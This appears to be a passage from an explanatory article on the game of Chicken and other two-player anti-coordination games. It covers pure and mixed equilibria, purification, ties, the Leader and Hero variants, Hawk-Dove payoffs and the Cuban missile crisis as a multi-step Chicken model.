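# Chicken and other anti-coordination games between two players with two strategies

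## The Chicken game and the ideas needed to analyse it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. In an anti-coordination game, two players have the same two options, and each does best by choosing the option the other does not choose. The best known is Chicken. Political scientists use it to model crises between armed states, and biologists, who call it Hawk-Dove, use it to model fights between animals of the same species.

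The name Chicken comes from a dare between drivers. *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, by the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959), gives an account of it that writers on the game still repeat. In it, two fast cars start towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road with a white line down the middle, and each driver has to keep the wheels on one side of the car on the line. Whoever swerves first is held in contempt. If neither swerves, both are likely to die.

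*Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne 2004), defines a game as a set of players, the actions open to each, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Here the players are the two drivers, A and B, and each has two strategies, to go straight or to swerve. Because the same pair of options arises in many contests without cars, we can call going straight "insisting" and swerving "yielding". A payoff is a number assigned to an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for outcomes that the player likes better.

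Each player has two strategies, so the game has four outcomes. A player's payoff is T for insisting while the other yields, R when both yield, S for yielding while the other insists, and P when both insist. The letters come from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they stand for temptation, reward, sucker's payoff and punishment. The example here uses T = 9, R = 7, S = 3 and P = 0, the values in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010), a laboratory experiment on Chicken. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

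| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **A insists** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to yield, A gets 9 by insisting and 7 by yielding, so insisting is A's best response, the strategy with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If A expects B to insist, A gets 0 by insisting and 3 by yielding, so A's best response is to yield. The same is true for B. A strategy that is the best response to everything the other player might do is called a dominant strategy, and Chicken has none. Neither driver can therefore work out what to do without some view of what the other will do.

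A pure equilibrium is a pair of definite choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Equivalently, each choice is a best response to the other. It is the simplest case of the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced around 1950. With only four cells, one can find every pure equilibrium by checking in each cell whether either player would gain by switching while the other stayed put.

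| A's choice, B's choice | A alone switches | B alone switches | Pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, yield | 7 becomes 9 | 7 becomes 9 | No |
| Insist, yield | 9 becomes 7 | 3 becomes 0 | Yes |
| Yield, insist | 3 becomes 0 | 9 becomes 7 | Yes |
| Insist, insist | 0 becomes 3 | 0 becomes 3 | No |

So there are exactly two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, and in each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The driver who swerves gets only 3 and may resent it, but would have done worse by going straight too.

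In an equilibrium, as Osborne explains, each player chooses the best action given a belief about the other player, and that belief is correct. In Osborne's idealised setting, correct beliefs come from long experience of the same game against ever-changing opponents. Two strangers on a road may lack this experience. They may each insist, expecting the other to yield. Each driver's action is then sensible given that belief, but the two actions belong to different equilibria, and the drivers crash. The definition also does not favour one of the two equilibria over the other.

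The Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous two-by-two game, differs from Chicken in the order of the two lowest payoffs. If we swap S and P in the running example, a player who yields to an insister gets 0, and each player gets 3 when both insist. Insisting is then dominant, because it gives 9 rather than 7 if the other player yields and 3 rather than 0 if the other insists. The only equilibrium is for both players to insist, although they would both prefer mutual yielding.

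An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The crash in Chicken is not Pareto efficient, because every other outcome is better for both drivers. The other three outcomes, including the two equilibria, are Pareto efficient, but the drivers get a total of 14 when both yield and 12 at either equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium need not give the players the highest possible total, which Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, count among its most intriguing features. Chicken is a fairly mild case, since the driver who yields alone gets 4 less than under mutual yielding and the other gets 2 more.

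Adding payoffs across players treats the numbers as amounts, whereas the search for pure equilibria used only their order. Osborne gives the example of a player who ranks three outcomes first, second and third. Payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking as well as payoffs of 100, 0 and −2 do. In the driving game, replacing the 0 for a crash with −1,000 would leave the same two cells as equilibria. Finding them therefore does not require deciding how much worse it is to die than to look like a coward.

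The sizes of the payoffs matter once chance is involved. If A thinks B is equally likely to insist or yield, yielding gives A an average of 5 (half of 7 plus half of 3) and insisting gives 4.5 (half of 9 plus half of 0), so A should yield. If T rises from 9 to 12, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but insisting now averages 6, so A should insist. A player may also deliberately choose at random, and a rule for doing so, such as "insist with probability one half", is called a mixed strategy. Chicken has one equilibrium in mixed strategies besides the two pure ones, and when T is 9, each player in it insists with probability two-fifths. Duffy and Feltovich get this figure by assuming that players are risk neutral about money, meaning that they value a gamble at its average. The money amounts are not the right payoffs for a player who dislikes gambles.

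### Where the names come from

Russell wrote about Chicken to criticise nuclear brinkmanship, the policy of pressing a dispute to the edge of war. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, had popularised the word, and Russell thought that the governments of East and West had both adopted the policy from the drivers who played Chicken. He objected on moral grounds that people call the game decadent when boys play it and risk only their own lives, yet each side admires the wisdom and courage of its own statesmen when they play it with hundreds of millions of lives. The passage contains no payoffs or equilibrium, but it fixed the association between Chicken and the arms race.

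Rapoport and Chammah (1966), in *The Game of Chicken*, turned Chicken into a laboratory game that pairs of people played over many rounds. Their paper appeared in a journal of behavioural science and again in a technical report from a conference of the Group Psychology Branch of the US Office of Naval Research, which suggests that the game interested the military as well as behavioural scientists.

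Biologists reached the same structure from a puzzle about animal fights. Many species have weapons that could kill a rival but rarely use them. Male snakes of many kinds wrestle without biting, and mule deer crash antlers but do not attack an opponent that has turned away. The accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked instead whether restraint could benefit the individual animal, with payoffs measured by their contribution to reproduction. The animals do not need to reason, because those whose strategies have higher payoffs leave more descendants.

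Histories of the game often trace Hawk-Dove to this paper, but Maynard Smith and Price did not write down a table with two strategies, and they had no Dove. They programmed five strategies for a contest of many moves and simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. A "Hawk" always fights dangerously, until it suffers a serious injury or its opponent leaves. A "Mouse" never fights dangerously and retreats at once from an opponent who does. Winning added 60 to a contestant's payoff and a serious injury subtracted 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. Of the five, the stable strategy was "Retaliator", which fights dangerously only in reply.

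Still, their results for contests among only Hawks and Mice form a game of Chicken. A Hawk averaged 80 against a Mouse (T), a Mouse averaged 29 against another Mouse (R) and 19.5 against a Hawk (S), and a Hawk averaged −19.5 against another Hawk (P). These payoffs rank in the same order as in the drivers' table.

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) presents the two-strategy version under the heading of hawks and doves. An animal either escalates, or displays and retreats if its opponent escalates. Winning is worth V and injury costs D. Two animals that choose the same strategy are equally likely to win, but if both escalate, the loser is injured. In an interview recorded in 1997, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, Maynard Smith recalled inventing the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when talk of hawks and doves was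 everywhere.

There are further names. Weisstein, in *Chicken Game*, lists "snowdrift game" as a synonym, after a story in which two drivers sit behind the same drift and each hopes that the other will shovel. In a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, call the two strategies "concede" and "defy", and write W for the value of winning, L for the cost of losing and C for the cost of catastrophe. Set side by side, the versions look like this:

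| Version | Yield | Insist | T | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Feltovich | cooperate | defect | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Maynard Smith and Price, two of five strategies | Mouse | Hawk | 80 | 29 | 19.5 | −19.5 |
| Maynard Smith and Parker | display | escalate | V | V/2 | 0 | (V − D)/2 |
| Dixit and colleagues | concede | defy | W | 0 | −L | −C |

Every row has the ordering T > R > S > P, the third only if the loss from injury exceeds the value of winning (D > V). The ordering also follows from preferences alone, without numbers. In Osborne's Hawk-Dove exercise, each animal prefers to be aggressive towards a passive opponent (T > R) and passive towards an aggressive one (S > P), and a passive animal prefers a passive opponent to an aggressive one (R > S). Together, these three preferences give the whole ranking. The names suggest cowardice in one literature, peaceableness in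 another and cooperation in a third, but they all describe the same game, and its ranking implies none of these traits.

### What the one-shot table leaves out

Osborne writes of games in this form that "time is absent from the model". Each player chooses a strategy once, without knowing the other's choice. A strategy can be a plan with conditions, such as "swerve if the other car is still on the line at fifty metres", but the player cannot revise it during play. Russell's drivers watch each other the whole length of the road and can change their plans as they go. Most of what makes the dare frightening happens before it is settled whether either of them will swerve.

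Dixit and colleagues show how much one has to add to the four-cell table to restore this. They model the October 1962 stand-off over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba by extending the table over thirteen steps, one for each day of the crisis. At every step each side concedes or defies. If at least one concedes, the game ends with the payoffs in the table. If both defy, catastrophe occurs with some probability, and otherwise the game moves on to the next step, where that probability is higher. The probability reaches 1 only at the thirteenth step. If play gets that far, the two sides face the ordinary table, in which joint defiance means certain disaster.

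In the table, a crash is certain if both players insist, but in 1962 the risk was gradual, and each further day of defiance carried only a chance of war. The leaders controlled that chance poorly. For example, a local Soviet commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and had an American U-2 reconnaissance plane shot down. On the day the American blockade of Cuba began, President Kennedy put the chance of war at 20%, and a later estimate attributed to him is between one in three and even. Strategists call it brinkmanship when one side deliberately uses such a risk to make the other give way.

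The table also describes a game in which both players know all the payoffs. In the thirteen-step model, each side knows how bad catastrophe would be for itself but can only guess how bad it would be for the other. Some possible opponents would prefer catastrophe to backing down. For them P is greater than S, so they never concede. A side whose opponent keeps defying it therefore cannot be sure that the opponent is playing Chicken at all.

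The game also leaves out communication. Drivers can shout or flash their lights, and in 1962 the two governments exchanged letters throughout, though this did not always make things clearer. As Dixit and colleagues recount, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy on a Friday, offering to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that American missiles leave Turkey as well. The Soviet leadership had discussed and approved both letters and was looking for a better deal, but Kennedy's advisers concluded that hard-liners had forced the second on Khrushchev, or even that he had lost control.

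## Why two pure equilibria exist and exclude each other

Chicken has two pure equilibria, while other two-by-two games can have one or none. The number depends on four payoff comparisons. A compares T with R if B yields, and S with P if B insists. B makes the same two comparisons with B's own payoffs, which may differ from A's in a general table.

A player gains T − R by insisting against someone who yields, and S − P by yielding to someone who insists. If neither difference is zero, their signs determine the player's best responses.

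| T − R | S − P | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | The opposite of the other's choice |
| negative | negative | The same as the other's choice |
| positive | negative | Insist, whatever the other does |
| negative | positive | Yield, whatever the other does |

Each player fits one of these four rows, so there are sixteen combinations. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) sorts them by their equilibria. In twelve combinations, at least one player has a dominant strategy. The other player has a single best response to it, so the game has one pure equilibrium. For example, a government with Chicken payoffs does best to yield to an opponent who prefers catastrophe to backing down.

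In two combinations, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. The standard example is Matching Pennies, in which two people each show one side of a coin. One wins a dollar from the other if the sides match and loses a dollar if they do not. In every cell, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so there is no pure equilibrium.

The remaining two combinations have two pure equilibria each. If both players want to match, the game is a coordination game, and its equilibria are the two cells where they make the same choice. If both want to differ, it is an anti-coordination game, and its equilibria are the two cells where their choices differ.

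In a symmetric game, A and B have the same four payoffs, so they belong in the same row of the table. One cannot want to match while the other wants to differ, so a symmetric two-by-two game without ties always has at least one pure equilibrium. Such a game is an anti-coordination game exactly when T > R and S > P. In the running example, T − R is 2 and S − P is 3. Chicken also requires R > S, but anti-coordination does not, so other games meet the condition too.

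### Why knowing the equilibria is not enough

Like any two outcomes of a game, the two equilibria cannot both happen in one play, since A cannot both insist and yield. This is often harmless in other games, but it causes trouble in Chicken because the equilibria are not interchangeable. Equilibria are interchangeable if, for any two of them, combining one player's strategy from the first with the other player's strategy from the second always gives another equilibrium. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) calls a game solvable if its equilibria meet this condition. Every two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, is solvable in this sense, so each player can pick any equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind.

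Chicken is not solvable in Nash's sense, because combining strategies from its two pure equilibria does not always produce an equilibrium. If each driver chooses the strategy from the equilibrium they prefer, they crash, and if each chooses the strategy from the one they like less, they both swerve. Neither outcome is an equilibrium, though swerving is much better for both drivers than crashing.

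So a driver who has worked out both equilibria still does not know what to do, because the driver insists in one and yields in the other. Suppose each driver privately tosses a coin to pick an equilibrium, then plays their part in it. They pick different equilibria half the time, and each driver averages 4.75, compared with 6 if both acted on the same toss.

Coordination games can have the same problem. In one of Nash's examples, the first equilibrium pays the players 1 and 2, and the second pays them 2 and 1. Nash listed the game as unsolvable, but added that in empirical tests people tended towards the first equilibrium. They may well have picked the safer strategy, since if the players aim for different equilibria, the one aiming for the first loses only 1 while the other loses 4. But both outcomes are equilibria, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

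### Renaming one player's strategies

Renaming the strategies turns an anti-coordination game into a coordination game. Suppose "A first" is the name for each player's strategy in the equilibrium that favours A, so that A plays it by insisting and B plays it by yielding. A then plays "B first" by yielding, and B plays it by insisting. The payoffs are the same as in the original table, with the rows in a different order.

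| | B chooses "A first" | B chooses "B first" |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses "A first"** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses "B first"** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |

The equilibria are now the cells in which both players choose the strategy with the same name. Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017) note in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* that anti-coordination games in general have the same properties as coordination games once we rename one player's strategies. The new table resembles Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one.

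The renaming is harmless for many purposes because it changes nobody's payoff from any pair of actions, so every equilibrium remains an equilibrium. Classifications of games rely on this. Each player can strictly rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 pairs of rankings. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) recount in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* that only 144 remain if we ignore the names of the strategies, and 78 if we also ignore which player is which. Germano also treats relabelled games as equivalent in *On Some Geometry and Equivalence Classes of Normal Form Games*. Leaving ties aside, Germano finds three classes of two-by-two games, with zero, one and two pure equilibria, so anti-coordination games do not form a separate class.

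The renaming does matter when people use the names to decide what to do. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, describes two pedestrians who approach each other and must each step left or right. The rule "keep right" works for everybody, but Chicken has no such rule. If everyone follows "insist", everyone crashes, and if everyone follows "yield", each driver has a reason to insist instead. The rule "A first" would work, but only if both drivers know which of them is A.

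Renaming the strategies introduced that knowledge. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) points out that relabelling a symmetric game can produce an equivalent game that no longer looks symmetric. Here, A gets 9 and B gets 3 when both players choose "A first", so the table no longer looks symmetric. Drivers who meet by chance may have no way to tell which of them is A and which is B.

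Players who cannot tell their roles apart cannot arrange to choose different strategies, so they can reach only symmetric equilibria, in which both follow the same strategy. Laruelle and Rocha (2022), in *Discrimination in Heterogeneous Games*, study randomly paired members of a single population who do not know their own type. If they also ignore their opponent's type, a coordination game has three symmetric equilibria: everyone chooses one strategy, everyone chooses the other, or everyone mixes. An anti-coordination game has only the mixed one. If people can instead react to a visible but irrelevant feature of their opponent, anti-coordination games gain further symmetric equilibria, in which people treat some types differently from others, while coordination games gain none.

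All this depends on the players being exactly alike. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) also requires payoffs to match exactly, on the grounds that exact matches are common in situations people have designed, and leaves near-symmetry to future work. Real drivers are never exactly alike, but a difference between them helps them coordinate only if both notice it and draw the same conclusion from it.

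### The mixed equilibrium

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries. Neither pure equilibrium of Chicken does, because in each the drivers act differently. So there must be another equilibrium, in which both drivers insist with the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1.

Write q for the probability that B insists. On average, A gets (1 − q)R + qS by yielding and (1 − q)T + qP by insisting. Insisting is therefore better than yielding by

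(1 − q)(T − R) − q(S − P).

If this is positive, A should insist for certain, and if it is negative, A should yield for certain. A is willing to mix only if it is exactly zero, which requires

q = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

In the example, B must insist with probability 2/(2 + 3) = 2/5, the figure Duffy and Feltovich report. A must also insist with probability 2/5, because otherwise B would not be willing to mix.

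Against a driver who insists two-fifths of the time, yielding averages 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 and insisting averages 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so neither choice is better. If both drivers independently insist at this rate, they crash 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both yield 36% of the time. They reach one of the pure equilibria, where one yields and the other insists, only 48% of the time.

A plot of both players' best responses shows all three equilibria. The plot is a square with the probability that A insists on the horizontal axis and the probability that B insists on the vertical axis. A's best response is to yield when B's probability of insisting is above 2/5 and to insist when it is below 2/5. At exactly 2/5, all of A's choices are equally good. A's curve therefore starts in the top left corner, runs down the left edge to a height of 2/5, crosses to the right edge, and follows that edge to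 the bottom. B's curve starts in the same corner, follows the top edge as far as 2/5, drops to the bottom edge, and follows that edge to the right.

The two curves meet in the top left corner, where A yields and B insists, and in the bottom right corner, where A insists and B yields. They also cross where both insist with probability 2/5. The curves are made of straight pieces because, as Osborne explains, a player's average payoff is linear in that player's own probability. In a coordination game the corner equilibria are at the bottom left and top right, and in Matching Pennies the curves cross only once, in the middle.

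The game has no fourth equilibrium as long as T > R and S > P. If one player's choice is certain, the other's only best response is the opposite choice. If both players mix, each must be indifferent between the two strategies, which happens at only one pair of probabilities.

### A worse crash and a higher payoff

Suppose the cars become faster and the payoff from a crash falls from 0 to −27. S − P rises from 3 to 30, and the equilibrium probability of insisting falls to 2/32, or 1/16. The drivers now crash once in 256 meetings, down from about once in six. Each driver's average payoff rises from 5.4 to 6.75.

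A worse crash leaves both drivers better off in the mixed equilibrium because each then yields more often. A driver who is willing to mix gets the same average payoff from both strategies, so the equilibrium payoff equals the payoff from always yielding. A driver who always yields never crashes, and so never receives the −27. They get 7 if the other driver also yields and 3 otherwise, and the other driver now yields fifteen times in sixteen, up from three times in five. The argument needs R to be greater than S, as it is in Chicken.

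In an exercise by Osborne, drivers learn to feel guilty about not stopping at an intersection. If guilt takes 1 off every payoff from insisting in the running example, T falls to 8 and P to −1. The probability of insisting then falls to 1/5, and the equilibrium payoff rises to 6.2, even after subtracting the guilt.

There is reason to doubt that real drivers would benefit in this way, because the whole gain comes from the change in behaviour. If drivers went on insisting two-fifths of the time after the crash payoff fell to −27, their average payoff would drop to 1.08. Each would then have a strong reason to yield, since yielding would average 5.4 and insisting −5.4. But the definition of equilibrium does not describe how they would come to insist only 1/16 of the time, or how many crashes would happen before they did. If they play one of the pure equilibria, nobody crashes, so the −27 does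 not affect anyone's payoff.

Another problem is that A has no motive to insist with probability 1/16 rather than 1/2, or never, because A is indifferent in the mixed equilibrium. A's probability has to be 1/16 to make B indifferent, which A has no reason to care about. Rasmusen (1996), in *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, notes the peculiar consequence that when one player's payoffs change, the other player's mixing probability changes. In Rasmusen's tennis example, changing one of the receiver's payoffs to 90 does not change how the receiver plays.

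In zero-sum games the effect can be reversed. *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* (1984) discusses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's observation that, in two-by-two zero-sum games where both players mix, raising a payoff makes each player use the corresponding strategy less often.

People do not reliably behave like this. In laboratory Matching Pennies games with very lopsided payoffs, players strongly favour the strategy that offers their own highest payoff, and the equilibrium predicts their behaviour badly. The mixed equilibrium has done better in Hawk-Dove. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) found play close to it when all subjects belonged to one population, but the same people moved towards a pure equilibrium when the experimenters split them into two populations and matched each person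 with members of the other.

### Purification

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi answered the problem about motives with an argument called purification. A payoff table is only an approximation, because it omits real drivers' moods and small preferences, which the other driver cannot see. Harsanyi showed that if we add them to the game, players who never randomise can still produce the frequencies of the mixed equilibrium.

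In the running example, with P back at 0, suppose each driver gets a small bonus x for insisting, which may be negative. The bonus is equally likely to be anywhere between −a and a, independent of the other driver's bonus, and known only to the driver who gets it. If the other driver insists with probability q, insisting is better than yielding by 2(1 − q) − 3q + x, or 2 − 5q + x. A driver should therefore insist if x is above 5q − 2 and yield if it is below.

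In a symmetric equilibrium both drivers use this cut-off, and the probability that a bonus lies above it must itself equal q. Solving for q gives

q = (a + 2) / (2a + 5).

When a is 1, drivers insist if their bonus is more than 1/7, which happens about 43% of the time. When a is 0.1, they insist 40.4% of the time. As a shrinks towards zero, the probability of insisting, q, approaches 2/5, its value in the mixed equilibrium.

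Almost every driver now has a definite reason for their choice, and nobody has to keep the other driver indifferent. Drivers who feel slightly bold go straight and those who feel slightly timid swerve, which looks random to everyone else. The frequency of going straight stays close to 2/5 because if more drivers did it, the payoff from doing so would fall and only the bolder ones would still want to. With a crash payoff of −27, the same calculation gives (a + 2)/(2a + 32), which approaches 1/16 as a approaches 0. The fall in how often drivers go straight therefore doesn't depend on indifferent drivers choosing the right odds.

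Osborne offers a simpler interpretation of the mixed equilibrium, in which drivers also don't randomise. Perhaps two-fifths of drivers always insist and the rest always yield, and they meet at random. Each driver then faces the same odds as in the mixed equilibrium.

Purification explains well why anyone would behave as if mixing in these proportions, but it gives no reason to expect the mixed equilibrium over the pure ones. With a equal to 1, A always insisting and B always yielding is still an equilibrium, because a bonus of at most 1 cannot outweigh a payoff difference of 2 or 3. Harsanyi's theorem covers both pure and mixed equilibria in almost all games. It assumes that the private differences are independent, so it does not apply to drivers whose moods rise and fall together.

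### Ties

So far T has differed from R, and S from P. Ties between other payoffs don't change the equilibria, because players don't compare those payoffs when choosing a best response. A two-person version of one of Osborne's examples has such a tie. Two witnesses to a crime each gain v if the police are told, but calling lowers the caller's payoff by c, which is less than v. Calling is the yielding strategy, and it gives v − c whether or not the other witness calls, so R and S are equal. With T at v and P at 0, the game has the usual three equilibria, and in the mixed one each witness stays silent with probability c/v.

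A tie between S and P creates infinitely many equilibria. Suppose P rises from 0 to 3 in the running example, so that crashing is no worse than yielding alone. A driver who is certain that the other will insist is now indifferent, while a driver who thinks the other might yield should insist. Every pair of strategies in which at least one driver insists for certain is therefore an equilibrium, including mutual insistence and the two old equilibria. A tie between T and R has a similar effect. If T falls to 7, every pair in which at least one driver yields for certain is an equilibrium.

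Germano shows that games like these lie on the boundaries between the classes. As P rises towards 3, the mixed equilibrium moves towards the crash, and at P = 2.9 each driver insists about 95% of the time. At P = 3 the infinite family of equilibria appears. Above P = 3 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual insistence is the only equilibrium.

Ties can also make the number of equilibria even. In another of Nash's examples, both players get 1 in one cell and 0 in the other three. Suppose they get 1 when A insists and B yields. That cell is an equilibrium, and so is the opposite one, where A yields and B insists, because neither player can get more than 0 by switching alone. The game has no other equilibria. Nash called the equilibrium where both get 0 an example of instability. The slightest chance that B will yield is enough to make A insist.

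Such games are mathematically rare. Harsanyi's *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points* gives a new proof that almost all finite games have a finite, odd number of equilibria. The exceptions have measure zero, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of producing one. But rules often set the payoffs in real contests, and rules easily produce ties. For instance, a contest that pays nothing to a player who backs down, and nothing to either player if both fight, has S = P = 0.

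## Chicken's payoff ordering and what changes when it is altered

Chicken's payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P. Because T > R, a driver is tempted to go straight if the other swerves, and S > P gives a driver reason to swerve if the other goes straight.

The middle inequality, R > S, does not affect best responses, because it compares two outcomes in which the player swerves. It means that a driver who swerves would rather the other driver swerved too.

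The full ordering also implies T > S, so each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. Because T > P and R > S, a driver is better off if the other swerves, whether or not they swerve themselves.

### Six orderings, three games

Anti-coordination requires only T > R and S > P. Of the 24 strict orderings of four payoffs, half have T above R, and half of those have S above P, which leaves six. These form three pairs of equivalent orderings, because exchanging the names "yield" and "insist" for both players swaps T with S and R with P without changing the game.

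| Game | Ordering | The same game with the names exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | S > P > T > R |
| Leader | T > S > R > P | S > T > P > R |
| Hero | S > T > R > P | T > S > P > R |

We can choose one ordering from each pair by using "yield" for the strategy that the players would rather both choose than both avoid, so that R > P. P is then the lowest payoff in all three games. Since only a player who insists can get P, yielding is the cautious strategy.

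Rapoport (1967) introduced the names in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, where he asked what happens when one player moves away from the cautious outcome. In Chicken, the player who switches to insisting is called an exploiter because they gain and the other player loses. In the other two games both players gain, but a leader gains more than the other player and a hero gains less. In all three games, both players lose if both switch.

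Rearranging the payoffs 9, 7, 3 and 0 gives an example of each game.

| Game | T | R | S | P | Probability of insisting in the mixed equilibrium | Average payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2/5 | 5.4 |
| Leader | 9 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 6/13 | 63/13, about 4.85 |
| Hero | 7 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 4/13 | 63/13, about 4.85 |

Fort and Sicardi illustrate Leader with a traffic example in *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 × 2 Spatial Games*. Two drivers are waiting to enter a crowded one-way road from opposite sides when a small gap appears. Both are better off if one of them takes it than if both wait for a gap big enough for two, and the driver who goes does best.

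An example of Hero is two friends without phones who want to go to a party. If one sets out to collect the other, they both get there, but the driver cannot drink. If both wait, they stay at home. If both set out, they miss each other and spend the evening on the road. Setting out is the "insisting" strategy, although the word fits it badly. Fort and Sicardi treat the player who cooperates with a non-cooperator as the hero, but under their ordering that player gets S, the highest payoff. In Rapoport's sense, the hero is the player who does not cooperate.

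### Who would rather mix

In Leader and Hero, both players prefer either pure equilibrium to the mixed one, because even the worse-off player gets 7 in a pure equilibrium and about 4.85 on average from mixing. In Chicken, the driver who yields gets 3 in a pure equilibrium and would prefer the mixed one, which gives 5.4 on average despite a 16% chance of a crash.

This does not depend on the numbers. In the mixed equilibrium, a player gets the same average payoff from yielding as from insisting. The average from yielding lies strictly between R and S, because the other player sometimes yields and sometimes insists. In Chicken, R is above S, so the average is also above S, and the player who yields in a pure equilibrium would do better if both players mixed. The average from insisting lies between P and T, so it is below T in all of these games. In Leader and Hero, R is below S, so the average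 is below S as well as T, and the mixed equilibrium gives each player less than either pure equilibrium would.

In Leader and Hero, both players gain from any method of deciding who insists, even one that always favours the same person. In Chicken, the driver whom such a method disfavours can object that they would do better if both swerved. But they cannot gain by changing strategy alone, because swerving is still their best response to someone who is certain to go straight.

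The two averages of 63/13 are equal for a simple reason. Working out the payoff in general gives

(TS − RP) / (T + S − R − P),

which stays the same if T and S change places. Leader and Hero with the same four numbers differ only in that exchange. They do differ in how often players insist. Gaining 4 by insisting against a yielder is less attractive than gaining 6, and gaining 9 by yielding to an insister is more attractive than gaining 7. In equilibrium, players choose the cautious strategy 69% of the time in Hero and 54% of the time in Leader. Experiments in *The 2 × 2 Game*, the 1976 book by Rapoport, Melvin Guyer and David Gordon, found a difference in the same direction: people were much more cautious in Hero.

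### The borders of Chicken

Exchanging two payoffs that are next to each other in Chicken's ordering turns it into a different game. There are three such exchanges.

| Change to the running example | New ordering | New game |
|---|---|---|
| P rises above 3 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| T falls below 7 | R > T > S > P | Concord |
| R falls below 3 | T > S > R > P | Leader |

Chicken becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if mutual insistence is made less bad than yielding to an insister. A player facing an insister then loses by yielding, whereas in Chicken they gain by it. Fort and Sicardi make the opposite change, starting from the Prisoner's Dilemma and making mutual defection more damaging until it is worse than being exploited.

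This difference matters to biologists who study altruism between relatives, because they usually want a model in which helping has a cost to the helper. Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, shows that Chicken fits that form only if help has a negative cost, so he rejects it as a model of such altruism. The same objection applies to Leader and Hero.

At the border with Concord, players are no longer tempted to insist. Yielding becomes dominant, and both players get their favourite outcome. Penalising insisting can produce this change. The guilt in Osborne's exercise took only 1 off each payoff from insisting, so the game was still Chicken. If it took off 3, T would be 6 and P would be −3, and neither player would have a reason to insist.

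The Volunteer's Dilemma, with ordering T > R = S > P, is the boundary between Chicken and Leader. The two witnesses to a crime were playing this game. Yielding gives the same payoff whatever the other player does, so the mixed equilibrium must give that payoff too. If R drops to 3 in the running example, each player insists two-thirds of the time and averages 3, the same as the yielder in a pure equilibrium. The yielder prefers the mixed equilibrium only when R is above 3.

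If S rises past T, Leader becomes Hero. When S and T are equal, the players no longer disagree about which equilibrium is better and only need to choose different strategies.

Leader and Hero also meet where R equals P, because the cautious strategy changes there. Bach or Stravinsky usually has this tie. Its older name is Battle of the Sexes, which Marshall uses for Leader. Each player insists by going to the concert they prefer and yields by going to the other's favourite. If both insist or both yield, they end up at different concerts and get nothing. But if a person sitting alone would rather hear the composer they like, P is slightly above R, the ordering is T > S > P > R, and the game is Hero with the strategy names exchanged. The hero is the person who gives up their favourite concert so that the two can be together.

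### Two formulas and when they give Chicken

Two widely used models base the payoffs on a prize or a task, and each produces Chicken's ordering only for some values. Simply assigning numbers such as 9, 7, 3 and 0 leaves unexplained why a contest should have that ordering.

In Hawk-Dove, with a prize worth V and an injury that costs C, the payoffs are T = V, R = V/2, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2. (Maynard Smith and Parker wrote D for the cost.)

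The differences that decide best responses are

T − R = V/2 and S − P = (C − V)/2.

In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a prize worth V, and when two hawks fight, the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. Hawk is always the better reply to a dove, since it gets V instead of V/2. Dove is the better reply to a hawk only if C exceeds V, because a dove gets 0 while a hawk averages (V − C)/2. The game is therefore Chicken when the injury outweighs the prize. If V exceeds C, hawk is the better reply to either strategy, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two hawks then average more than 0 each, but less than the V/2 they would get as doves.

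When the game is Chicken, players in the mixed equilibrium fight with probability V/C and have an average payoff of (V/2)(1 − V/C). With a prize V of 60 and an injury cost C of 100, as in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, animals act as hawks 60% of the time and average 12. If they all acted as doves, they would average 30.

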